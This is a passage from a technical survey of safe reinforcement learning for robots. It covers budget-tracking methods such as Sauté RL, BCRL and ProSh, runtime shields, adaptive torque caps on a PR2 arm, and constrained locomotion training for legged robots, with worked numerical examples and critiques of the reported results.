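The repair is to make the remaining budget one of the policy's inputs. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, did this for limits that must hold in every run ("Sauté" is short for "safety augmented"). The remaining budget, z, starts at the full budget d, and the software subtracts each cost as it occurs:

z₀ = d, z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t)/γ

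Without discounting, γ is 1 and the update is plain subtraction. With discounting, dividing by γ rescales the remaining budget to the current step, so unused budget grows. At γ = 0.99, a discounted budget of 2.5 becomes about 6.8 after 100 steps without a violation.

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), a second paper by the same group, illustrates why the extra input matters. Two routes to a goal pass through the same hazard and cross on the way. Each route stays within the budget, but a robot that switches routes at the crossing can exceed it. The right action at the crossing depends on how much of the budget the robot has already used, which it can't tell from its position alone.

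McMahan and Zhu's algorithms for anytime constraints, the caps that must hold at every moment, rely on the same idea. They add the cumulative cost to the state, remove actions that would break the cap, and solve the resulting unconstrained problem. Tracking the cost this way can greatly increase the number of states. If costs come in whole units, a budget of 25 has 26 possible remaining amounts, so the problem has up to 26 times as many states. If costs come in hundredths, it has up to 2,501 times as many. Rounding the costs keeps the problem manageable, but the policy may then exceed the cap slightly.

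### Sauté RL's penalty for overspending

An extra input does not by itself stop a robot from overspending. Sauté RL therefore also replaces the reward r with a reshaped one:

r̃ = r if z ≥ 0, and r̃ = −n if z < 0

where n is a large penalty. Violations within the budget cost nothing, but once the budget is overdrawn, the robot loses n at every step and earns no reward.

Raising n turns this into a limit on every episode. Suppose no policy can earn more than 30 per episode, and the best policy that never exceeds the budget earns 20. A policy that exceeds the budget in a share p of its episodes loses at least n in each of them, so it scores at most 30 − pn. It can beat the policy that stays within budget only if p is below 10/n, which is 10% for n = 100 and 0.1% for n = 10,000. As n goes to infinity, this share goes to zero. Because the penalty depends on each episode's own running total, episodes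 with low totals cannot offset those that exceed the budget, whereas a limit on the expected total would let them.

Real training uses a finite n and an imperfect learning algorithm, and the loss in performance varies widely. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) tested Sauté PPO on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On a hopping robot with a speed limit, Sauté PPO stayed within the budget and earned more reward than any other method. On the two tasks of driving to goals among hazards, it was also safe but earned almost no reward.

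### Raising the budget during training

The remaining-budget input also lets a designer change the budget during training, since a new budget only changes the starting value of z. Simmer, the method in the second paper by Sootla and colleagues, starts with a strict budget and raises it gradually to the target. They had observed that training with a lower budget usually produced smaller bursts of cost.

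One version of Simmer adjusts the budget with a proportional-integral (PI) controller. After each round of training, it subtracts the observed cost from a scheduled reference budget to get the gap e, then changes the budget by K_p e plus K_i times the sum of recent gaps, up to a maximum step in either direction. If the reference is 10 and the observed cost is 6, the gap of 4 pushes the budget up. Costs above the reference push it down. The other version uses Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, to choose whether to lower, keep or raise the budget. When costs are well above the reference, it receives a reward of 2 for lowering the budget and a penalty of 1 for keeping or raising it.

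Simmer assumes that the robot can do its task even at the strictest budget on the schedule. It reduces violations during training but does not eliminate them. Sootla and colleagues think preventing all violations is nearly impossible for a robot that has to discover the hazards by itself.

### Which actions a remaining budget permits

Sauté RL penalises the robot after it exceeds its budget. Budget-Conditioned Reachability (BCRL), the method in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026), instead rules out actions before the robot takes them. BCRL learns from recorded data alone, which suits settings where trial and error would be dangerous.

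BCRL first ignores the reward and estimates Q*(s, a), the lowest expected future cost that any policy could achieve after taking action a in state s. If δ is the remaining budget, the permitted actions are those with

Q*(s, a) ≤ δ

The method then looks for the policy with the highest reward that uses only permitted actions. Suppose a car is approaching a crowded crossing, and its lowest possible future cost is 5 if it squeezes through, 2 if it passes wide, and 0.5 if it waits. With a remaining budget of 6, the car may do any of the three. With 3 it may pass wide or wait, and with 1 it can only wait. Q* does not depend on the reward or the policy being trained, so BCRL needs no Lagrange multiplier.

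Brahmanage and Kumar prove that in a deterministic environment, where each action has one possible outcome, subtracting costs and following this rule keeps the total within the budget. The proof doesn't hold when outcomes are random. Suppose an action costs nothing now but has a 10% chance of leading to a state where the lowest future cost is 20, and otherwise leads to one where it is zero. Ignoring discounting, Q* is 2, so the rule permits the action with a budget of 3. If the bad outcome occurs, the robot has 3 left and needs at least 20, so the rule permits no action.

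Their solution is to adjust the budget for luck:

δ′ = V*(s′) + (δ − Q*(s, a))/γ

where V*(s′) is the lowest expected future cost from the new state. In the example, the budget becomes 21 after the bad outcome and 1 after the good one, and the average is still 3. The robot always has a permitted action, but the guarantee now covers only the expected total. A robot that has had bad luck receives a larger budget, so this version does not cap the cost of an individual run.

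### Benchmark results and ships in the Singapore Strait

Brahmanage and Kumar tested BCRL on 38 simulated tasks, with three budgets and three training runs per task. In the table, a cost above 1 means the average cost exceeded the budget. CAPS trains several policies and switches between them according to the remaining budget. LSPC learns a cautious policy, then optimizes reward while staying close to that policy.

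| Task group | BCRL reward / cost | CAPS reward / cost | LSPC reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym (21 tasks) | 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.36 / 0.76 | 0.34 / 1.10 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8 tasks) | 0.58 / 0.67 | 0.57 / 0.86 | 0.60 / 1.01 |
| MetaDrive driving (9 tasks) | 0.69 / 0.81 | 0.38 / 0.54 | 0.74 / 1.24 |

BCRL was the only method in the table whose average cost was within the budget on all 38 tasks. On one button-pressing task, however, the mean was 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10. Numbers between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation much above 0.5, so some of the results behind that mean were well over budget.

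The length of training also partly explains LSPC's poor results. When Brahmanage and Kumar trained it for a million steps and kept its best policy, it earned about as much reward as BCRL, or more, on all nine driving tasks, at lower cost. But they had to test policies in the simulator to choose the best one, which methods that learn only from recorded data are not supposed to need.

The maritime test used two years of ship-tracking data from the Singapore Strait. A simulated ship received a reward of 100 for reaching its destination and a cost of 1 for each ten-second step within 555 metres of another ship. The other ships followed their recorded routes. In the most congested fifth of scenarios, human captains had spent 30% of steps within that distance, and BCRL spent 26%. BCRL reached the destination in 88% of runs, CAPS in 73% and LSPC in 23%, but CAPS and LSPC spent less time close to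 other ships (23% and 17% of steps).

BCRL offered the best compromise, but its safety gain over the captains was small and the learned ship failed to arrive in 12% of runs. It also travelled more slowly, at 3.65 metres per second against the captains' 4.44. Brahmanage and Kumar point out that a close approach doesn't necessarily mean a collision was imminent, so the result is weak evidence about collision risk. The replayed ships also could not react to the learned ship, whereas real crews would.

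### Shields that use the remaining budget

A shield is a filter between the policy and the machine that replaces unacceptable actions before they take effect. In ProSh, a method by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the policy has a risk budget and chooses how much of it to assign to each possible action. If the predicted average cost exceeds the budget, the shield sometimes substitutes a backup action, the one with the lowest predicted cost. For example, if the policy's choice has a predicted cost of 4, the backup has a predicted cost of 1 and the budget is 2, the shield uses the backup two-thirds of the time, because (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2.

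This mixing keeps the expected cost within the budget, but individual runs can exceed it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues regard this as an advantage. In their example, with an expected-cost limit of 0.5, the best policy chooses between a risky action and a safe one with equal probability and earns an average reward of 0.5. Sauté RL cannot find this policy because one of the paths after the risky action costs more than 0.5. Excluding the policy is a flaw if the cost represents battery wear, but if it represents an injury, excluding such policies is the reason to use an every-run limit.

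The Constraint Projection Safety Shield, which Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposed for driving, converts the remaining budget into a limit for the next step:

τ_t = g × (B − C_t)/(T − t)

Here B is the budget, C_t is the cost so far and T is the episode length. The factor g is at most 1 and falls in dense or rapidly changing traffic. With g = 1, a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps gives a starting limit of 0.025. If the policy's action would cost more than the current limit, τ_t, the shield replaces it with the action that has the lowest predicted proximity risk. If the cost estimates are accurate and an acceptable substitute always exists, the total cannot exceed the budget in any run, because no step can use more than an equal share of what remains.

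The formula needs a graded cost. An indicator cost of 1 is far above the allowance of 0.025, so the shield would block every violation until about the last 25 steps, then allow a violation at every step. Tomashevskiy's cost instead rises as the car approaches unsafe positions, so small allowances are meaningful.

In four simulated driving tasks, the shield cut the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The experiment compared the shield only with the same policy unshielded, so it doesn't separate the benefit of tracking the budget from the benefit of having any shield. A shield with a fixed limit would have been the natural comparison. The reduction was much smaller in merging traffic under the most changeable conditions, where the rate fell from 0.0254 to 0.0198.

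### Wrong predictions and missing alternatives

All three methods that block or replace actions depend on predicted costs. Brahmanage and Kumar tested this dependence by stopping the training of BCRL's cost predictor early. They describe the effect as minor, which is true of the goal-reaching tasks, but on a task where a car drives in circles, stopping at 20% of training raised the average cost from 0.50 to 2.79 times the budget. On a task with a rolling ball, increasing the setting that controls how optimistic the cost estimates are, from 0.2 to 0.3, raised the cost from 0.07 to 3.09 times the budget.

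If ProSh's cost predictions are wrong by at most Δ, the expected cost can exceed the budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 allows an excess of 20, which is more than the budgets of 5 and 10 in the experiments. ProSh did much better than this worst case in practice, but the guarantee is weak unless the predictions are very accurate.

A robot can also reach a state where every action would exceed the budget. For example, a car travelling too fast to stop before a pedestrian buffer will enter it whichever action the shield selects. BCRL's rule should detect this in advance because Q* includes future costs, whereas Tomashevskiy's shield checks only the cost of the next action and relies on a good enough substitute being available. When no action is permitted, the version of BCRL for small, fully known problems takes the action with the lowest expected cost, and ProSh switches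 to its backup. Both are reasonable emergency measures, but neither keeps the total cost within the budget.

### Unused budget loosens the limit

Even a tracking method that works as designed lets the robot use budget left over from earlier steps. In its benchmark tests, BCRL divided the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps, much as Tomashevskiy's shield does. A car that has used only 5 of its 25 units by step 900 of 1,000 has 20 left for the last 100 steps, or 0.2 per step, which is eight times the starting rate of 0.025. A pedestrian who meets the car then gets less protection because the car drove carefully earlier. To prevent this, a designer can cap the per-step allowance at its starting value and let the unused budget lapse.

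## A robot arm whose torque cap depends on its failure rate

A designer can also stay within a budget by making each violation less harmful. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (Held, McCarthy and colleagues, 2017) did this for a robot arm that had learned a task in simulation and then had to adapt to a different environment. The budget limits expected damage, and the arm stays within it by adjusting its torque cap, the largest turning force that any of its motors may apply. The cap is low while the arm makes many mistakes and rises as mistakes become rarer. The aim was to stay within the budget after every update, not just the last.

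### From expected damage to a torque cap

Let d be the damage done in a time step and D_safe the budget, so the requirement is E[d] ≤ D_safe. The designer also defines a safety constraint, such as a maximum tilt for a cup, and assumes that damage can occur only when the robot breaks it. If p_u is the probability of a violation and d_max is the worst damage a violation can do, then

E[d] = p_u × E[d | violation] ≤ p_u × d_max

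Held and colleagues next assume that the worst damage is proportional to the torque cap, so d_max = α × T_lim. Dividing by α, and letting D_safe now stand for the budget divided by α, gives the rule

p_u × T_lim ≤ D_safe

With D_safe = 1, a predicted violation rate of 0.2 permits a cap of 5, and a rate of 0.05 permits a cap of 20.

The budget is now in units of torque. A designer who starts from a real tolerance, such as one broken cup a month, needs α to convert it to torque, but Held and colleagues left measuring damage at different torques outside the scope of their paper.

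The rule also treats frequency and severity as interchangeable. Both caps in the example allow an expected damage of 1, but the worst single violation is four times as bad under the cap of 20. A designer who could not accept even a rare violation at that torque would also need a fixed ceiling. The simulated arm had a fixed ceiling of 3 newton metres (N·m).

### How the algorithm resets the cap

The algorithm starts with a cap below D_safe. Because p_u cannot exceed 1, the expected damage is within the budget even if every step breaks the constraint. The robot runs a batch of episodes, the learning algorithm updates the policy, and the software measures the share of steps that broke the constraint. That share was measured with the old policy and the old cap, so the algorithm adds two allowances before it sets the new cap.

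One allowance covers changes to the torque cap. The policy draws each torque from a normal distribution, and the software reduces any torque above the cap to the cap. Raising the cap therefore changes only the torques that the old cap would have reduced. The algorithm counts all of these as unsafe and adds their probability as the allowance, however small the increase in the cap.

The other allowance covers the change of policy. The learning algorithm, TRPO, limits the size of each update through a setting δ. From δ, Held and colleagues estimate the share of actions that could differ after the update, 1 − 2Φ(−√(δ/2)), and again assume that every changed action is unsafe. The new cap is

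T_lim = D_safe / (p_u + Δ₁ + Δ₂)

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the two allowances. Suppose D_safe is 1, the measured violation rate is 0.10, the policy asked for more than the cap on 4% of steps, and δ is 0.01, which makes Δ₂ about 0.056. The predicted rate is 0.196 and the new cap is about 5.1.

Δ₂ also limits how high the cap can go. To speed up adaptation, Held and colleagues raised δ to 0.05 in the test environment, which makes Δ₂ about 0.126. At this setting, even a policy with no violations has a cap of at most about eight times D_safe, so the cap of 20 in the earlier example cannot be reached.

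### Swirling a cup of almonds

One seven-joint arm of a PR2, a two-armed research robot, had to swirl a cup in a horizontal circle without tipping it. Each episode lasted 200 steps of 50 milliseconds. A step counted as a violation if the gripper tilted past the angle at which the cup might spill.

In the simulated test, Held and colleagues reduced the arm's masses and damping by a factor of 10 to 100 after training, so the policy had to control an arm with dynamics it had not been trained on. D_safe was 0.5 and the torque cap started at 0.1 N·m. Each update used five episodes and could raise the cap by at most 5%, so reaching 3 N·m takes at least 70 updates, or about 58 minutes of robot time.

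The baseline arm had a fixed torque cap of 3 N·m. Both arms often violated the constraint at first, but the baseline did so at full torque and its expected damage was large, while the adaptive arm's expected damage stayed below 0.5. When either allowance was removed from the algorithm, the arm exceeded the limit. In tests with four values of D_safe, some runs exceeded the limit because the batches were small, and larger batches fixed this.

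"Expected damage" in these results is the product p_u × T_lim. The results show that the algorithm controls this product, but they don't establish that it predicts breakage. A test on the real PR2 came closer to measuring damage. With a cup full of almonds, the adaptive arm spilled an average of 7.8 almonds in 10,000 steps, against 18.2 for an arm with no torque limits, a statistically significant difference over five repetitions. However, a constant low cap might have done as well, and the charts show caps and expected damage but not task reward, so the loss in performance is unknown.

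The real robot also started outside the algorithm's safety condition. Its joints had much more friction than the simulated ones, so Held and colleagues set the first torque cap at 1.8 N·m, with D_safe at 1.3. If every step had been a violation, expected damage would have been 1.8. The start was within budget only if fewer than 72% of steps were violations, and the three runs stayed within the limit. A real arm needs some minimum torque to move, and that minimum may be too high to keep expected damage within budget if every step is a violation.

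### The same rule for a car

Held and colleagues illustrate their definitions with driving, though they ran no driving experiments. The constraint is a minimum distance from any pedestrian, and the budget is fewer than 0.1 major accidents per 100 million miles (one per billion). The cap applies to speed instead of torque, because a slow car does less harm if it slides on a wet road.

Suppose the worst result of coming too close to a pedestrian is one major accident. The rule then allows one intrusion per billion miles, as if every intrusion caused an accident. If only one in 10,000 did, the same budget would allow an intrusion every 100,000 miles. Using the worst damage instead of the average makes the rule far too strict when the constraint includes a wide margin. The budget is also very hard to verify by counting accidents, because showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low takes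 about three billion miles without an accident.

*Safe Speed Control and Collision Probability Estimation Under Ego-Pose Uncertainty* (2020) applied a similar trade-off to a car-like robot. Its controller estimated the collision probability at each possible speed limit, up to 4 metres per second, and ruled out any limit whose probability exceeded a threshold, which was lower for higher speeds.

### Whether damage is proportional to torque

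The linear assumption holds when a joint starts from rest, friction is negligible, and the comparison is over the same angle. The energy the joint gains is the torque multiplied by the angle, so doubling the torque doubles the energy. Over the same length of time, however, doubling the torque quadruples the energy.

If damage grows with the square of torque, the linear rule sets the caps too high. With damage equal to T² and a budget of 1, the caps of 5 and 20 allow expected damages of up to 0.2 × 25 = 5 and 0.05 × 400 = 20, so the arm would become more dangerous as its failures became rarer. The correct caps would be about 2.2 and 4.5. Held and colleagues note that other damage functions can replace the linear one, so the fix is easy if the designer knows the right function.

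Another 2017 paper from the same Berkeley laboratory, *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues), also used a squared cost. It multiplied the predicted probability of a collision by the square of the robot's speed, which favored lower speeds for the quadrotor and model car wherever a collision seemed likely.

Later work on arms often limits energy directly. A torque cap limits how quickly an arm can gain energy but not how much it gains, since even a weak motor can keep accelerating the arm. In *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions*, Califano, Logmans and Roozing (2024) built a filter for a seven-joint Franka arm that changes the commanded torques only as much as necessary to keep kinetic energy below a maximum. The energy can exceed that maximum if a person pushes the arm and the filter doesn't account for the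 push. The excess settles at the power of the push divided by a gain γ, so a 2-watt push with γ = 10 per second leaves the energy 0.2 joules above the maximum.

In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) limited the kinetic energy of an arm that picks small objects from a person's palm to 0.30 joules. With a moving mass of 0.93 kilograms, that allows about 0.8 metres per second. In 360 handovers with 12 people, contact forces stayed below 10 newtons, well under the 50 that the researchers treated as the threshold of discomfort. Their claim that the energy limit guarantees the force limit is too strong, because force also depends on how abruptly the arm stops. An arm with 0.30 joules of kinetic energy exerts an average of 30 newtons if it stops within one centimetre, and 100 if it stops within three millimetres.

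A single constant α can't describe harm to people either. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) sets a separate energy threshold for each body part, and distinguishes between parts that the robot has clamped and parts that can move away.

### One cap for seven joints

Held and colleagues used the same cap for every joint, although equal torques do not produce equal forces at the hand. A torque of 3 N·m can produce 5 newtons at a point 0.6 metres from the joint, but 30 newtons at 0.1 metres. A cap low enough to keep the wrist's force small may leave the shoulder too weak to do the task.

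Later systems that learn on physical arms have tended to limit force where the tool meets the object. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for training real robots, limits how far the target position can be ahead of the arm during contact, but allows fast movement in free space. Its low-level controller acts like a spring and damper, so a smaller gap between the arm and its target means a smaller force. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the upper bound on this force as k_p Δ + 2 k_d Δ f, where k_p is the stiffness, k_d the damping, Δ the largest permitted gap and f the control frequency. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, a damping of 1 newton-second per metre, a gap of 5 millimetres and a frequency of 1,000 Hz, the force cannot exceed 20 newtons.

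*SHaRe-RL* (2025) trained an arm to insert an industrial connector, with a separate force limit for each axis. Each limit is high in free space and tightens as the measured contact force grows. These limits and the spring-and-damper bound do not depend on how often the robot has failed, so a mistaken estimate of the failure rate cannot loosen them.

### Violation rates from five episodes

Estimating p_u from five episodes is the weakest part of the original method. If none of the five contains a violation, the true share of episodes with violations could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. In the extreme case where the episodes with violations consist entirely of violations, a cap of eight times D_safe would make the expected damage about 3.6 times the budget. The 5% limit on increases helps because one lucky batch can raise the cap only slightly, while a bad batch can lower it immediately.

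The allowance for a new policy is also less cautious than it looks. If each action has a 13% chance of differing from the old policy's, practically every 200-step episode contains at least one changed action. An early change can leave the cup tilted for many later steps, so the share of unsafe steps could rise by more than 13 percentage points.

Kahn and colleagues dealt with scarce data by raising the predicted collision probability when their model was uncertain. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) also accounts for uncertainty, checking each action of a real Franka arm as it learns to insert a USB plug. If the predicted risk is too high, or too little evidence supports the prediction, a recovery policy learned from human demonstrations takes over. Across simulated and real tasks, this reduced unsafe events by 13.4% to 57.1% compared with an earlier recovery method, but the paper offers no guarantee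 of zero violations.

Smaller policy updates reduce the other source of uncertainty. In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) adapted a simulation-trained policy for a four-legged robot by training less than 1% as many parameters as full retraining would, with a recovery policy as backup. While learning to trot, the robot failed an average of 7.5 times with full retraining and the same backup, and did not fail with the smaller updates. For jumping, the smaller updates averaged 2 failures. Full retraining with the backup averaged 17.5 according to the paper's table, but 27 according to its text.

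### Loosening on evidence or on a schedule

The reason to let a cap loosen is that fixed limits can prevent learning. In *CHEQ-ing the Box* (2025), a study of robotic polishing, a standard learning algorithm under strict force and speed limits covered less than half of the task in its first 300,000 steps. Without the limits, it learned the task but failed more than 6,000 times in the process.

Some recent methods loosen a robot's limits based only on training time, to make learning easier. *SATA* (2025) raises a legged robot's torque limits along a growth curve, and *GPO* (2026) expands the range of permitted actions in a similar way. A robot on such a schedule gets more torque even if it is still falling, so the schedule cannot replace a safety test on hardware.

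Other methods require the policy to pass a test first. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) expands the robot's permitted operating region in steps, and accepts each larger region only after a policy passes statistical verification there.

In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) test each new policy before it runs on the real machine. Their method, Dejavu, uses only data from the policy already in service. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take a recorded sequence of actions, the cost that followed counts double. Dejavu uses these weighted costs to calculate an upper confidence bound on the new policy's expected cost, and deploys the policy only if the bound is within the budget. The bound stays valid however often the software checks it, and successive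 tests share a fixed allowance for error. In the experiments, the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy was at most 10% under the method's assumptions, however many updates followed.

Dejavu stayed within that allowance on three simulated tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods, but it needs a lot of data. On two of the tasks it had a budget of 10 million steps in the simulated stand-in for the real world, which would take almost six days of continuous running at the PR2's rate of 20 steps per second. Collecting the data also requires a safe policy, and a robot in a new environment may not have one. A low initial torque cap is one way to provide such a policy.

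## Torque limits as small probabilities on seven legged robots

The PR2 arm could not exceed its torque cap, because software reduced any larger command to the cap. A designer can instead train a policy to stay within a torque range, and accept that it will sometimes leave that range. Kim and colleagues did this in 2023 with seven simulated legged robots. Six have four legs (Raibo, Hound, Go1, Mini-cheetah, Anymal B and Anymal C) and one, Atlas, has two. The robots weigh 11 to 135 kilograms, and the policy controls 12 joints on each.

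The policy chooses a target position for every joint 100 times a second, and a low-level controller converts the targets into torques 4,000 times a second. Because the policy never commands torques directly, it has to learn which targets lead to excessive torques.

### Three rewards and eleven constraints

Engineers who train walking robots often tune ten or more reward terms against each other. Kim and colleagues kept three terms, which reward the robot for following the commanded velocity, using little torque and moving smoothly. They turned the remaining requirements into 11 constraints of two types.

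Six of the constraints are probabilistic, which means they limit how often an undesirable event happens, and they use an indicator cost. They cover joint position, joint velocity, joint torque, ground contact by any part other than the feet, the height and tilt of the body, and departures from the intended gait. The other five are average constraints, which limit the mean of a physical quantity and use that quantity as the cost. They cover foot slip, unwanted body motion, foot clearance, foot height and left-right asymmetry.

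Average constraints let the designer write most limits in familiar units. To make a robot lift its feet at least 7 centimetres on average, the designer sets a limit of −0.07 metres on the negative of the clearance (negative because every limit is an upper bound). Raibo ended up lifting its feet by 11 centimetres on average. However, a robot that alternates between lifts of 4 and 10 centimetres also meets the limit, and it may trip on the low ones. An average would also suit torque badly, because long periods of gentle walking would offset a spike that damages a gearbox.

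### What a limit of 0.025 allows

The software reads each joint's permitted torque range from the robot description file, a standard file that lists a robot's parts and motor limits. Each joint outside its range adds 1/12 to the cost, and the average cost per step must not exceed 0.025. Kim and colleagues chose this limit instead of zero and describe it only as "fairly small". It happens to match Safety Gym's budget.

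The paper doesn't specify how the costs of the 12 joints combine. Dividing each joint's cost by the number of joints makes most sense if the software then adds the costs, so that a step with every joint out of range has a total cost of 1. On that assumption, a budget of 0.025 allows an average of 0.025 × 12 = 0.3 joints out of range per step. At 100 steps a second, that is 30 violations a second, counting each joint out of range for one step as one violation.

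The limit on violations applies to the 12 joints together, so it does not protect each joint equally. If 11 joints always stay within their torque limits, the twelfth may exceed its own on 30% of steps. A designer worried about one weak knee motor would need a separate constraint for it.

How strict a limit is also depends on the cost it applies to. Kim and colleagues used 0.025 for body contact too, but a bad contact has a cost of 1 instead of 1/12, so the limit allows bad contact in 2.5 steps per second.

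### The measured torque costs

All seven robots finished far below the torque limit. The table shows their costs as joint violations per second, again assuming that each robot's cost is the sum of its joint costs.

| Robot | Torque cost | Joint violations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Hound, Go1, Anymal B (simulated) | 0.000 | under 0.6 |
| Raibo, Mini-cheetah (simulated) | 0.001 | about 1.2 |
| Anymal C (simulated) | 0.002 | about 2.4 |
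| Atlas (simulated) | 0.004 | about 4.8 |
| Raibo (outdoors) | 0.002 | about 2.4 |
| Permitted limit | 0.025 | 30 |

A cost of 0.000 does not establish a zero-violation policy, because any value below 0.0005 rounds to it.

Kim and colleagues calculated the outdoor figure from about 25 minutes of sensor data, collected while Raibo walked a hiking route and a campus route. Over those 150,000 steps, a cost of 0.002 means roughly 3,600 violations across the robot's 12 joints. Each lasts a hundredth of a second, so together they equal one joint being out of range for 36 seconds. If no two joints were ever out of range at the same time, 2.4% of steps contained a violation.

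It is unclear whether this harms the motors, because the indicator cost does not record how large the overloads were or whether they lasted long enough to heat a motor. The low-level controller also updates the torque 40 times per policy step, so a cost based on one reading per step could miss short peaks.

The outdoor test is still valuable because constrained training only indirectly shaped the policy that ran on the real robot. Kim and colleagues applied the constraints to a "teacher" policy that had access to information available only in simulation, such as ground friction. They then trained a "student" policy, without constraints, to imitate the teacher using ordinary sensor readings. The data showed that the student had learned from the teacher to stay within the three limits that the robot's sensors could check directly: joint position, velocity and torque.

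### A barrier and a limit that follows the policy

Kim and colleagues enforced all 11 constraints with logarithmic barriers of the form log(d − J_c)/t, where d is the budget, J_c is the discounted cost and t is a setting that controls how sharply the barrier rises. The slope of the barrier acts as a price per unit of cost:

price = 1 / (t × (d − J_c))

The limit of 0.025 per step corresponds to a discounted budget of 2.5. At t = 100, the setting used for all seven robots, the constraint's weight in training is 0.005 when the policy's cost is 0.5, 0.1 when the cost is 2.4, and 1.0 when the cost is 2.49. A constraint that the policy meets by a wide margin therefore has almost no effect on training, and engineers can leave it on for every robot.

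The logarithm is undefined when the cost exceeds the budget, as it does for almost any untrained policy. Kim and colleagues solved this with a limit that starts loose and tightens. Before each update, the algorithm sets the working limit to

d_now = max(d, J_c + α × d)

with α = 0.02. If the first policy has a cost of 40, the working limit is 40.05. The policy is then just inside a steep barrier, which pushes its cost down, and the limit follows. When the cost falls below 2.45, the working limit settles at 2.5.

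The working limit also rises if the cost rises, so only the steepness of the barrier drives the cost down. In the example, the gap is 0.05 and the barrier's slope is 0.2. Raising α to 0.2 widens the gap to 0.5 and reduces the slope to 0.02. In a test with that setting, Raibo's unwanted body motion stayed at 0.44, above its limit of 0.35. A very small α keeps the barrier steep but can slow early training. With any α, the method permits large violations while the policy learns, which rules it out for training on a physical robot without other protection.

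The barrier also leaves part of the budget unused, and t determines how much. With a limit of 0.025 on joint position, Raibo's cost was 0.004 at t = 10, 0.015 at t = 100 and 0.023 at t = 1,000. The robot followed commands less well at t = 10 and exceeded the body-motion limit at t = 1,000. P3O, which penalizes a policy only when it exceeds its limit, finished at exactly 0.025. The same limit can therefore lead to very different violation rates, depending on the algorithm and its settings.

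### Where to put the torque margin

Because the torque cost starts at the motor's specified limit, the method has no physical margin for torque. Ma, Ji and Gao (2024), in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, made a different choice for a simulated Go1. Their cost is a smoothed step centred on 70% of the torque limit:

cost = (1 + erf((τ − b)/σ)) / 2

where τ is the torque, b is 70% of the limit and σ sets how gradual the step is. The function erf rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the cost is close to 0 well below b, exactly 0.5 at b and close to 1 well above it. Negative torques have a matching boundary. For joint position and velocity, the boundary is 90% of the limit.

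Suppose a motor's limit is 30 newton metres (N·m), so that b is 21, and the step is fairly sharp. A torque of 25 N·m then has a cost of 0 under the indicator that starts at the motor limit, but almost 1 under the smoothed step. Ma and colleagues allowed a total cost of 2 per episode of up to 1,000 time steps, or about two time steps well above the boundary. Their setup is stricter about both which torques count and how often they may occur, and a designer could tighten either one without the other. Neither cost distinguishes a torque just above the motor limit from one far above it.

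The method, ACPO, also adapts the budget during training, but this is meant to let the robot find a good way of walking before the constraint becomes tight. It starts with a loose budget and alternates between two stages. The first maximises reward within the current budget. The second minimises cost while keeping the reward just achieved, and the cost it reaches becomes the next budget. If this process settles at the wrong cost, the algorithm moves the budget towards the intended value and resumes.

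ACPO earned 9% more reward than a log-barrier method with a fixed budget, and 8% more than one that tightened its budget on a preset schedule. All the methods met the limits, but only three of the eight costs affected the reward. The others, including torque, stayed near zero throughout training, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether 70% is a better starting point than 90% or 100%.

In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) compared penalties that start at different fractions of each limit, using a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. The penalty grows as the robot nears the limit. They limited the torque, velocity and acceleration of the joints and the rate at which commands change, with tighter limits for the arms than for the legs (4 N·m of torque compared with 20 N·m).

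| Penalty begins at | Steps with excessive arm acceleration | Velocity error (m/s) | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the limit | 3.50% | 0.40 | 27.45 |
| 70% of the limit | 0.10% | 0.30 | 35.00 |
| 90% of the limit | 0.16% | 0.30 | 37.20 |

The widest margin, with a penalty that starts at 50% of a limit, produced the most violations and the worst walking. Ordinary walking probably incurs so much penalty under this version that the robot cannot learn the task. At 60% of a limit, it already applies 36% of the largest penalty possible below the limit, while the version that starts at 70% applies none. When the penalty starts between 70% and 90%, the designer trades a little performance for slightly fewer violations.

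These results concern acceleration, and Panchal and colleagues do not report torque violations separately. They set their limits from the measured motion of an ordinary trained policy, so a violation means the robot moved more roughly than intended, which may not threaten the motors. They did not test which torque margin is best to start with, but it should depend on how close normal walking comes to the motor's limit.

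A designer can also build a margin into the budget. Lim and Yoo estimate a policy's cost from many short simulations, add allowances for sampling error and for data shaped by earlier policies, and require the total to stay within the budget. If the budget is 25 and the allowances come to 3, the estimate must be at most 22. This guards against underestimating how often violations occur, but it doesn't protect a motor during a violation. Protecting the motor requires a cost that starts below the damaging torque or one that grows with the excess. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) uses the second kind for a two-legged robot called Bolt. It defines the torque cost as the torque minus its limit and counts a violation when the result is positive.

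### The case for constraints over tuned penalties

Kim and colleagues favored constraints over penalties mainly because they take less engineering effort. In a small demonstration, they started with a robot that walked forward but slipped, touched the ground with its body and ignored the intended gait. Fixing all three faults with penalties took nine rounds of training. The penalty for body contact was too weak at 1 and 100 but worked at 10,000, and the penalty for slipping became so large that the robot walked worse. Constraints took three rounds, one per fault, and the final policy was slightly better on speed, slip and gait.

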